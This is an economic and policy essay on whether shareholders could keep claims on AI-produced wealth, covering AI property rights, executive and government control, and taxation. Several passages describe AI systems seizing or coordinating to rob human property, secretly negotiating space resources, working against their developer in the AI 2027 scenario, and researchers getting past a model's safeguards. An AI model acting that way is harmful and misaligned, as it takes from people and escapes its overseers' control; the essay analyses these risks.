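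They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These studies support the general mechanism, but in all of them both sides had something to sell.

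### How long people would have something to sell

Salib and Goldstein, like Thompson, rely on comparative advantage to keep human work valuable, but they also explain when it would fail. An AI that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its data centres, because people don't need chips to live and the AI could use its chips for more valuable work. It would not do so if it were short of energy, because people use energy too.

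Land creates the same difficulty. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area could supply an average of roughly 20 kilowatts, about 200 times the power a human body uses. Once AI systems wanted the land for electricity, a person's work would have to be worth more than those 20 kilowatts to pay for the food grown on it. Landowners could refuse to sell, but only if the AI systems respected their property rights, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

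Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had no use for human work. They recommend rights for AI systems of roughly human ability, and legal duties that would stop those systems from using their wealth to become much more powerful. But an economy able to settle distant galaxies would probably contain AI far beyond that level. Their proposal could therefore help people survive the transition but still leave claims on galaxies insecure afterwards.

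Even peace between humans and AIs would not necessarily preserve the existing division of property. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning everything left. Each side could then expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so it should prefer any settlement that gives it more. The other rows of the table show the same calculation for a stronger AI.

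| AI's chance of winning | Resources the war would destroy | Human share that both sides would prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% to 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% to 2% |

If people owned 90% of everything and the AI was 99% sure of winning a conflict, it would have little reason to accept existing property rights. It could demand nearly all of the property, and people would do better to agree than to fight. The AI would accept some deals that left people with more, but only as long as it gained from trading with them.

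### Whether other AI systems would fear being next

Guive Assadi thinks AI systems could have a reason to respect human property even if people produced nothing and lived entirely off their assets. He works at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He makes the argument in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview by Daniel Filan. Like Salib and Goldstein, Assadi would let AI systems earn wages and own property. He argues that the AI systems would then come to depend on the property system and would not want to damage it by robbing people.

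He compares humans to Alaskans, who own property worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to seize and divide it all. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then wonder who was next, and people who fear losing their property invest less. He also points to the confiscations after Russia's 1917 revolution, when industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

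Filan objects that AI systems could distinguish between owners who still do useful work and owners who don't, so robbing people would not threaten a working AI. Assadi replies that AI progress will make today's useful systems obsolete too, and that they will have savings to protect by then. A rule that took property from owners who were no longer useful would therefore endanger any owner who expected to become obsolete.

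But some AI systems might never become obsolete, because they or their owners could keep upgrading them. Filan imagines such systems doing 60% of all work. They could take everything from people and weaker AI systems, then run more copies of themselves on the computers they seized. Assadi answers that the weaker systems could strike, demand higher wages or destroy their own hardware before anyone seized it. Filan thinks valuable computers might become much harder to destroy. Neither has evidence to settle the point.

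The argument depends on other owners seeing the robbery of humans as a precedent, and there is little historical support for that. When Henry VIII took the monasteries' land, other English landowners did not conclude that property had become worthless, and many of them bought the land. The Russian collapse followed an attack on nearly all private property, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a powerful group robs only a group it regards as different. Thezvi expects AI systems to coordinate to rob humans in this way if people don't lose their wealth quickly enough by other means, and he says this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth and little power.

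The size of the human share matters too. Suppose that people own a fraction h of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. If the AI systems take everything, they have all the wealth, but with probability q the precedent later costs them all of it. Their expected share rises from 1 − h to 1 − q, so robbery pays whenever

q < h.

A risk of just over 1% is enough to deter the AI systems if people own 1% of the world, but the risk has to exceed 90% if people own 90%. The deterrent in Assadi's argument could therefore protect a small human holding quite well, and it is weakest in the future that the galaxy forecasts describe, where people own nearly everything.

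Giving AI systems property rights would also deprive AI shareholders of much of what they hoped to own. A developer's most valuable asset would become an independent worker entitled to its own wages. Filan asks why anyone would pay to build such a system. Assadi suggests that developers could train AI systems to hand over their wages voluntarily, or the law could give developers a partial stake in what each system earns. If the developer in the worked illustration kept a tenth of its systems' earnings and ended up with a tenth of the capital as a result, the investor would get 500,000 galaxies instead of 5 million.

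Filan questions voluntary payment because a developer that can reliably train an AI to give away its wages can presumably also train it not to rob anyone, so the property rights add little safety. Assadi partly agrees. He expects the first such systems to be easy to align but thinks later generations will drift away from the values of the first. He wants the property system in place before that happens, so that people still have some protection when training no longer provides it.

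## Whether executives or governments could override shareholders

If training works and AI systems do what people tell them, a shareholder's claim would depend on whose instructions the systems follow. Executives and engineers decide whom the models learn to obey, and ordinary shareholders have no access to that process, whatever votes their shares carry.

### Whether a chief executive could ignore the board

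A board can dismiss a chief executive because everyone else stops taking the executive's orders. Staff report to the successor, banks refuse the former executive's signature, and the police remove anyone who won't leave. An executive who had trained powerful AI systems to obey no one else might not need staff, banks or the police. Critics of the galaxy forecasts ask why such an executive would step down just because the board had a legal right to demand it.

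Scott Alexander replies that the plot would need too many accomplices. The executive would have to replace the researchers who train the models to follow their published instructions. The replacements would have to be loyal and extremely skilled, since a mistake could produce an AI that obeyed nobody. They would then have to spend months retraining every important model without any colleague asking questions or going to the government. The company would also need a lead over all other companies and countries combined.

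The conspiracy would also be hard to time. An executive who started early would have to hold it together for years, and one who started late would face a government that already watched AI companies as closely as it watched foreign rivals. Alexander compares the plot to a hospital director getting the staff to poison patients the director dislikes. He also notes that researchers on OpenAI's earlier safety teams criticised its leadership, quit and founded competitors.

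Simple arithmetic shows how much his argument depends on numbers. If each of n accomplices independently keeps the secret with probability p, then

chance that nobody talks = pⁿ.

If each accomplice has a 95% chance of staying loyal, the chance that all of them do is 0.6% for 100 accomplices, 36% for 20 and 77% for five. Real accomplices are not independent, since a careful plotter picks loyal people and one defector may encourage others. A plotter would need fewer accomplices if AI systems did most of the work of training their successors. Alexander considered this route and thought it required implausible assumptions about who has access to what, but companies decide who has access and can change those decisions.

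Critics add that each step in a plot could look harmless. For example, a company might train its models to follow the latest signed version of a public document, while one person secretly keeps the means to sign and publish a new version. The law may also do little to deter such a plot. Alexander, who is not a lawyer, suggested that a secret plot of this kind might count as conspiracy to commit treason, but American law limits treason to waging war on the country or helping its enemies.

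A company's leaders could also act together, which would remove the need to deceive most of their colleagues. One commenter who takes the galaxy forecasts seriously imagines a board that controls a superintelligence and uses shareholdings as a ready-made rule for dividing the universe. But the board members could do better with another rule. If the board had ten members who each owned 1% of the company, division by shares would give each of them 1% of the universe, while an equal split among themselves would give each 10%. Other shareholders would be relying on those ten people to give up nine tenths of what they could take.

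### The committee in *AI 2027*

Alexander's account of how money could survive refers to the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In that ending, a small group gains power over AI without a secret plot.

The scenario follows a fictional American developer called OpenBrain. In October 2027, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's best model may be working against it. The White House puts officials and company leaders on an Oversight Committee, which votes 6–4 to slow down. The next month, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national security, against OpenBrain's five leading American rivals. He effectively shuts down their most advanced projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20%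 to 50%.

The rivals' leaders accept this in exchange for concessions, including a place in the project. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, one of them the President. The full committee must approve any change to the models' instructions, and members can read one another's conversations with the models, so that nobody can get an AI's help in plotting against the rest. The rivals' shareholders get no seat on the committee. They presumably get the money from the sale, but they lose their stake in whatever those computers go on to produce.

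Shares keep their value in this story. By 2029, people with the right AI investments have become billionaires, and some billionaires have become trillionaires. Yet even the richest rank "below the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs." The American and Chinese AI systems secretly negotiate over who gets resources in space, and the American system gets most of them because its side is stronger. Shareholdings don't determine the split.

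Alexander thinks the scenario supports his view that money could survive, because a leader would need help from people whom the existing system had made rich. One critic sees the committee as a new ruling class that has replaced the shareholders, much as industrialists once replaced landed aristocrats. Both readings can be true, but the critic's matters more for claims on galaxies, because a trillionaire in this world can buy a penthouse in Manhattan but cannot make the committee recognize ownership of anything beyond Earth.

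The scenario leaves the committee's future open. Members who disagree might let Congress take over, or they might use the AI systems to end democracy and keep power indefinitely. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the ending a forecast, not a recommendation. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), in July 2026 they recommended an international deal under which several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence slowly and openly. The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, but the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, later reported that his median estimate for a similar milestone was mid-2028.

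### How the US government used its powers in 2026

Governments can limit what shareholders get without having a seat on a committee. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes how the US government controls private weapons makers without owning them. Most of the tools the government uses to do this could also work on AI companies.

| Power | What the government can do | What shareholders could lose |
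|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Stop buying from a company and bar contractors from using its products | Sales to the government and its suppliers |
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners can receive a technology | Foreign sales and foreign staff |
| Foreign-investment review | Block foreign buyers, cap their ownership or restrict their votes | The right to buy or vote, if they are foreign |
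| Defense Production Act | Make a company disclose its capabilities and fill government orders first, in extreme cases at controlled prices | Profits and the choice of customers |

Governments can gain power over AI companies without taking away anyone's shares. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation rarely begins with a seizure and has already begun in AI through export controls, dependence on government contracts, security vetoes and public stakes.

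The procurement dispute began with a $200 million Pentagon contract. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's model Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work.

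Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside the designation under one statute, which covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply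 Chain Risk* (2026).

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the Washington ruling could affect other American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's wishes. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The Commerce Department used export controls much more abruptly. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

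The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could get the model to help build a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so if the reports are right, the government acted on a warning from one of the company's owners.

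The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Letting a foreigner in the United States have controlled technology can count as an export, but only if the company releases the technology itself. Fable's users send questions and receive answers, but they never see the numbers that make up the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release. The government could reply that a rival might copy much of the model by training on its answers. But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

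The models returned before anyone had to settle that question. On 1 July, after nineteen days, Anthropic restored Fable worldwide under a private agreement with the government. The company promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and coordinate on future models, and it limited Mythos to approved American organisations, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

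A presidential order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release. The order stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The government approved a broad release about two weeks later.

The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both describe the framework as licensing in practice. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) notes that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's,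 perhaps a company in which the president's family had invested. Shareholders in the first company would keep their shares, but their company would lose the market.

The Pentagon contract was worth about a quarter of 1% of Anthropic's yearly sales at their October rate of $81 billion. Nineteen days without any sales at that rate would have cost Anthropic about $4.2 billion, and it lost less than that because it withdrew only two models. Its valuation nearly quadrupled between February and November despite both disputes, so investors evidently did not expect the government to take most of the company's value.

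The episode is less reassuring about a company that owned 5% of the world's capital, because the government would have far more to gain. The California ruling also took almost six months, while the Commerce Department cut off the models within hours. If AI progress became much faster, a rival could replace a company before it won in court.

### Bostrom's plan to make seizure costly

Bostrom proposed "open global investment" as a way to protect AI companies from governments. One or more companies would develop general AI, and people everywhere could buy their shares. Sovereign wealth funds (investment funds owned by states), pension funds and charities could also buy large stakes. Governments would encourage even rival powers to invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country.

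He illustrates the ownership with three classes of shares that carry the same right to profits. Class A has one vote per share and is open to everyone. Classes B and C have 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and a company could restrict them to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Class C might go to founders and other key parties. Countries that wanted more votes would have a reason to join.

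Under Bostrom's proposal, American leaders would promise not to nationalise the company, impose confiscatory taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Ideally they would put these promises into laws and treaties, although he thinks even informal pledges would help. The company would place some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad so that no government could seize everything. If the United States broke these promises, other countries could take the assets on their territory.

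The most unusual protection is a shared veto. Each of M countries would hold a cryptographic key, which works like a signature that nobody else can forge, and would use it to send regular messages to data centres in the United States. The data centres would keep running only while they received at least N valid messages. So

number of countries needed to stop them = M − N + 1.

With nine countries and N set at four, the data centres would stop if six or more countries withheld their messages, so no single country could coerce the company by threatening a shutdown. The device would have to resist tampering, because a government that had seized a data centre could try to disable it. Six countries could also use their veto to demand something unrelated to shareholders' rights.

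These measures work by reducing what a government would gain from a seizure. Let h be the fraction of the company's value within the government's reach, k the chance that foreign keys shut those assets down, and t the fraction of the company's value that the government already receives in tax. Ignoring every other cost, seizure pays if

h × (1 − k) > t.

If the government already collects the 21% federal tax on corporate profits and half the company's value is in the United States, the keys must work more than 58% of the time to make seizure unprofitable. If all of the value is in the United States, the threshold rises to 79%. Lawsuits and frightened investors would make seizure less attractive, but military value would make it more so. Moving models abroad would also deny the government less than moving a factory would, because a copy could remain in the United States.

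Bostrom's plan would not have prevented the June withdrawal. He deliberately leaves governments the power to block unsafe products and even stop development until a company meets safety standards. A government could misuse that power to ruin a company while keeping its promise not to nationalise it.

### Why powerful shareholders might defend the company

Bostrom relies mainly on shareholders' self-interest for political protection. Weapons makers protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important electoral districts. AI companies employ few people for their size, and voters may blame them for lost jobs. But if politicians, business owners and other influential people held shares, they would lose money from a seizure and have reason to oppose it. They would also worry that a government willing to break the rules to seize one company might take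 their other property next. Multinational companies already do this in countries with unreliable courts by bringing in prominent local families as co-investors.

Having influential shareholders should protect a company better against a seizure that benefits the public than against one that benefits the people who carry it out. A minister who owns a millionth of the company gains little by protecting it if seizing it would get them a seat on the committee that will run it. Influential shareholders might also accept a good price instead of fighting. British investors did well when their government ended the chartered companies' rule over territory, but they lost the territory.

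Since Bostrom wrote, the stock-market listings of SpaceX and Anthropic have made ownership more open, while the June order briefly barred foreigners from using models whose profits some foreigners shared. He would probably count the listings as progress, but he intends open investment mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which he thinks governance may need fundamental changes. He also expects much to depend on the values and competence of the few people in key positions if AI advances very fast. His plan could therefore help shareholders collect or sell their gains during the transition, but it offers no mechanism for enforcing titles to distant galaxies afterwards.

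### Whether open investment would be fairer than nationalisation

Bostrom also defends open investment as fairer than a project owned by the United States. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient. If a fraction p of the world's people own everything in equal parts and the rest own nothing, the coefficient is

G = 1 − p.

Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population, so if they all owned equal shares of a nationalised project, the global Gini coefficient for its ownership would be about 0.96. For stock ownership worldwide, Bostrom suggests 0.90 to 0.92. Standard databases don't measure this, so he starts from 0.89, the figure for world wealth, and raises it because financial assets are more concentrated than wealth in general. On these figures, ownership of the nationalised project would be more unequal than stock ownership.

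The calculation is correct, but comparing the share held by the richest 1% reverses the ranking. Under equal American ownership, the top 1% of the world's people would hold 1 ÷ 4.2, or about 24%, of the project. The richest 1% now own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger part of its stock. The table also divides the worked illustration's 20 billion galaxies under each pattern of ownership, using wealth as a proxy for stock in the last three rows.

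| | Equal ownership by US citizens | Ownership through world markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.96 | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Share of the top 1% | 24% | Almost 50% |
| Average in the top 1% | 60 galaxies | Almost 125 galaxies |
| Someone with $100 billion | 60 if American, otherwise 0 | 4 million galaxies |

The Gini coefficient compares everyone with everyone else, so it rises steeply when 95.8% of humanity has nothing. The share of the top 1% measures only how much that group holds, not how the rest is divided. People who mainly want to avoid excluding most countries should therefore give more weight to Bostrom's measure, while those who fear domination by a few very rich people should look at the share held by the top 1% or an even smaller group.

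Bostrom thinks equal ownership makes the nationalised project look more equal than it may be, since a few officials might control it in practice. Even as vice president, Harry Truman did not know that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, existed. Influence could matter more than ownership in a very rich world. Bostrom calculates that a small gift from one generous owner might satisfy most people's material wants in such a world.

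But Bostrom's own share classes also separate influence from ownership. If Class C made up 1% of the shares and Class A the rest, Class C would carry 91% of the votes. If a few dozen people held all of Class C, and Class A shares were spread as unequally as world stock ownership is now, the Gini coefficient for votes would be about 0.99. He offers the vote numbers only as an illustration and would prefer votes to be widely spread. A company with votes distributed this way would still share its profits with investors around the world, but it would distribute power less equally than a project in which every American had one vote.

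## Taxes, public ownership and giving

A government can slowly shrink shareholders' claims with an ordinary yearly tax, without seizing any company. Suppose the investor in the worked illustration, whose capital corresponds to 5 million galaxies, pays 2% of the fortune every year while smaller owners pay nothing. If everything else stays equal, the claim falls to about 660,000 galaxies after a century and 12,000 after three centuries. A one-time tax of 50% would leave 2.5 million. The small yearly tax eventually takes more than the large one-time tax, provided that governments keep collecting it and owners cannot escape it.

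Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier in some ways under full automation, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for working hard or starting companies. Voters also tend to consider income from capital, especially inherited capital, less fair than wages. But the tax would have to fall on capital, which would grow and move much faster than it does now.

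### Four possible taxes

Trammell and Patel's first choice is the one that Piketty recommended, a tax on capital with a rate that rises with the size of the fortune. Its main cost is slower growth. In an economy that grows by reinvestment,

growth rate = fraction of income reinvested × return on capital.

If capital returns 100% a year and owners reinvest half of that, the economy grows by 50% a year. Suppose a tax takes half of the owners' income, and the money goes to people who spend it all. If the owners still reinvest half of what they have left, growth falls to 25%. After ten years, the taxed economy is about a sixth of the size of the untaxed one, but it reaches the size the untaxed one had then about eight years later. If growth eventually stops at physical limits, the lasting loss comes from the delay, with about three more galaxies becoming unreachable each year.

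Taxing inheritances would probably do less to discourage saving. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that about half of what people leave behind is money they had kept in case they lived longer. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps starting with a grant to every baby. This tax would raise little if owners stopped dying, and a perpetual trust could avoid it unless the law taxed the trust at regular intervals.

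The economist Tom Holden objected that governments could tax consumption instead, which would let them equalise people's incomes after tax without redistributing capital. Trammell accepted the point in a note to the essay, but he expects such a tax to slow growth about as much as a tax on capital. He makes an exception for a flat tax on consumption whose revenue the government pays out in equal sums. It takes the same fraction of spending every year, so it gives nobody a reason to spend sooner. But if large investors earn higher returns than small ones, ownership still becomes completely concentrated under a flat tax.

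A consumption tax is also a poor way to limit claims on long-run resources. Suppose two owners have $100 million each, and one spends $5 million a year while the other spends $1 million. If the tax doubles the price of everything they buy for themselves and their budgets stay the same, the first owner pays $2.5 million a year in tax and the second pays $500,000. The more patient owner, who will end up with more of the world's capital, pays less, and an owner who reinvests everything pays nothing. Owners could also postpone their spending until a government with lower rates came to power.

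Natural resources cannot move abroad, and taxing them does not reduce their supply. But a government cannot collect more than the resources earn, which is now only about 5% of world income. If an acre earns its owner $1,000 a year and the tax is $1,100, nobody will want the acre. That limit would rise if resource owners came to receive most income, so a resource tax could raise much more by the time owners were dividing up planets and stars. Even then, tax payments from nine tenths of the reachable galaxies could never get back to Earth.

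Governments could also make large owners spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, as American law does with charitable foundations. This would stop patient owners' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. Trammell and Patel point out that some owners would get around the rule by "spending" on research and other things that are really investments.

### How fast capital could leave

Owners can avoid a national tax on capital by investing somewhere else. Most machines stay where they are, but their owners can put all new investment in another country. Suppose an investor starts with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which then raises its tax. If the investor reinvests all returns in the other country, then after t years

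capital in the low-tax country ÷ capital in the high-tax country = 2 × [(1 + r) ÷ (1 − d)]^t − 1.

Here r is the yearly return after depreciation, and d is the fraction of its value that capital loses each year. The table shows how long it takes until the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital.

| Return after depreciation | Depreciation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 8.3 years |
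| 5% | 5% | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 30% | 1 year |
| 100% | None | 7 months |
| 100% | 30% | Less than 5 months |

Trammell and Patel give rounder figures for the cases without depreciation: about a decade at a 5% return and one year at 100%. By the formula, the low-tax country would have three times as much after a year at 100%. The third row is the most relevant to the near future because 30% is their depreciation rate for AI chips. Even at ordinary returns, owners of such chips could shift most of their capital within a year or so.

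Two other changes would make it easier for owners to leave a country. Factories now need skilled workers nearby, but robot factories could operate almost anywhere. Owners could also move machines to international waters or into space. A state keeps jurisdiction over the space objects it registers and can tax companies based on its territory, so a company that moved its machines into space would also have to move its registration to avoid that state's taxes.

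If countries agreed to charge the same tax, investors would have no tax reason to move their capital abroad. Rich countries have sometimes forced others to cooperate on tax. In 2010, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. The threat worked because Switzerland needed access to a much larger economy. Under full automation, a tax haven could attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it, much as Davidson thinks a leader in AI might. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but they call this hope tenuous.

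Governments already find wealth taxes hard to keep. The OECD counted twelve members that taxed people's net wealth in 1990 and only four in 2017. Norway and Switzerland still tax it every year, mostly at rates of around 1% or less.

### Whether workers would pay for it

Albrecht objects that owners could avoid even a worldwide tax on capital by no longer saving. If savers insist on a 3% return after tax, they will let the stock of machines shrink until the remaining machines earn that much. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall.

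The earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 2 shows how large this effect could be. Without a tax, accumulation stops when capital per worker has tripled. If governments everywhere take 40% of the return after depreciation, savers require a return before tax of 5% instead of 3%, so accumulation stops when capital per worker is only about 1.4 times its original level. Wages end up 15% lower than without the tax. The revenue covers only about two thirds of that loss, so workers would be worse off in the long run even if they received all of it.

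Albrecht's objection is strong for a tax on all capital in an economy that still depends on workers. It is weaker for a tax on very large fortunes. If the rich sold some of their capital, smaller savers who wanted the same 3% might buy it, and the stock of machines would not have to shrink so much. Under full automation, the people without capital would also have little in wages to lose. They would lose from slower growth, but they would gain a share of an income that would otherwise go entirely to others. (Albrecht notes Basil Halperin's point that a government could still tax consumption or land in such an economy.)

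### Which policies would still work after automation

Growiec and colleagues compare policies by the kind of income they affect. Since physical capital eventually receives nearly all income in their model, they conclude that two policies would reduce inequality most reliably. One is universal basic capital, which gives every citizen income-producing assets. The other is universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, provided that taxes on capital pay for it and it grows with capital income. A fixed payment would become trivial as the economy grew, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby for slow increases.

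Proposed taxes on the use of AI models usually charge by the token, the small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. A token tax could reduce inequality at first, because few people own AI software. It would do badly in the long run if software's share of income fell towards zero, because it would raise less and less revenue. If that share stayed constant, the tax would retain some effect.

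Wossnig describes several American proposals of this kind from 2026. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, and Amodei suggested a 3% levy on revenue from using models. Dave Friedman objected that developers decide how their models divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. The price of a token has also fallen so fast that any fixed charge would soon be either prohibitive or negligible. Britain has taxed the revenue of some large digital businesses at 2% since 2020, but it did not design that tax for AI.

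*AI 2040* suggests that governments cap the number of robots and AI chips, auction permits to make them, and share the proceeds among citizens. Growiec and colleagues think this would be harder to evade than a tax on existing capital, provided governments closely watched the zones where companies could build.

In Wossnig's simulation, a yearly wealth tax of 2% cuts the Gini coefficient for wealth from 0.63 to 0.15, and a 1% tax cuts it to 0.19. An income tax that pays for a basic income leaves it at 0.58, since it does little to change who owns the capital. The large fall under the wealth tax is partly a result of how the model is set up, in which owners hand over shares at their accounting value, share prices do not react, and the state ends up owning most of the capital.

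Wossnig also assumes in the simulation that little capital leaves the country. At a wealth tax of 5%, only 7.6% of household wealth is abroad. He took this response from studies of existing wealth taxes, in economies where returns are low and production still needs workers. Trammell and Patel argue that both conditions would change, so his result is better evidence about a wealth tax adopted soon than about one adopted after full automation.

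In countries that import AI, a wealth tax on residents does not reach the foreign developer. In Wossnig's example, the developer takes its profit out of the country as a licence fee. The table shows how far different taxes limit the developer's purchases of local capital.

| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Capital owned by foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
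| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

A tax on robots misses most of the profit, which comes from the developer's model. The tax on fees works best at keeping ownership in the country, but its 30% rate is higher than most tax treaties allow. Either of the last two taxes would also reduce the income of the developer's shareholders, wherever they lived.

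### Who would control the capital

Governments can share tax revenue in ways that give citizens very different amounts of power. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 9 June 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give to individuals, from least to most.

| Arrangement | What people receive | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary giving | Whatever owners choose to give | None |
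| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | They can vote for governments that tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Money or services from shares the state owns | The state votes the shares on their behalf |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote the shares and collect the dividends themselves |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Ownership of particular machines | They can redirect, stop or even destroy the machines |

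Moving from basic income to a sovereign wealth fund also helps with capital flight. A government loses tax revenue when a company moves abroad, but if it owns shares in the company, it is still entitled to dividends. The fund's weakness is that politicians decide what to do with the money. Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

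Kill switches are meant to replace the strike. Today, workers can stop production by staying at home, which gives them some influence even over a government that ignores their votes. If machines did the work, people could keep a similar influence by being able to stop them. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and building ways to destroy essential equipment would be very risky. They include it mainly to show how far control could go.

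Governments could also hand out cash and let people buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why that might fail. Many people might save too little or invest badly. Widely spread ownership may protect everyone from domination by a few, a benefit that individual buyers have no reason to pay for. A large fund may also get better investments than a small saver can.

People who receive shares may also sell them. In 1992, Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs cheaply to investors who gained control of valuable businesses. Growiec and colleagues would therefore ban people from transferring or accumulating their basic capital. The ban would keep ownership equal, but it would also prevent holders from selling shares they expected the government to cancel.

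### Public stakes in AI companies

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a policy document on 6 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The fund would own assets that grow with AI and pay money to citizens, including those with no investments. OpenAI calls the document's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on its accompanying web page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The company received more than 400 responses and in August announced grants to 14 independent projects, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

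Altman raised the idea of a government stake with the Trump administration in early 2025 (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). On 2 July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and the administration were discussing a 5% stake. Under the plan, other leading American developers would give up similar stakes, and a vehicle modelled on Alaska's fund would hold them all. It was unclear whether the other companies would agree, and the plan might need an act of Congress (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). The government had already taken a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel in August 2025.

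At OpenAI's March valuation, 5% was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders published on 18 June would take far more, through a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, paid in shares. His Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says that a seven-member commission would use the votes from these shares to block decisions that harm the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* quotes Sanders's argument that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should benefit humanity.

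Sanders expected the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay every American more than $1,000 a year, which would take about 5% of the fund's value annually. Fast-growing technology companies seldom pay such high dividends, so the fund would probably have to sell shares or press the companies to pay out more. At the earlier rate of $25,000 a galaxy, the Sanders fund would give each American a claim on about four fifths of a galaxy, compared with one two-hundredth from a 5% stake in OpenAI.

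According to the text from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the bill deals with dilution by also taxing later share issues, including stock that employees receive. Companies with other businesses would first have to separate their AI business if the bill's rules required it. But half of the stock would not always carry half of the votes. At Anthropic, a fund with half of the ordinary voting stock would have only about a quarter of the votes on general matters because of the founders' special share, unless the law overrode the company's charter.

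Critics told The Center Square, a news service, that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. A one-time tax on existing stock is harder to escape than a yearly tax, because the government already has the shares by the time owners can react. The tax on shares issued later is easier to avoid, because a founder could start the next AI company in another country.

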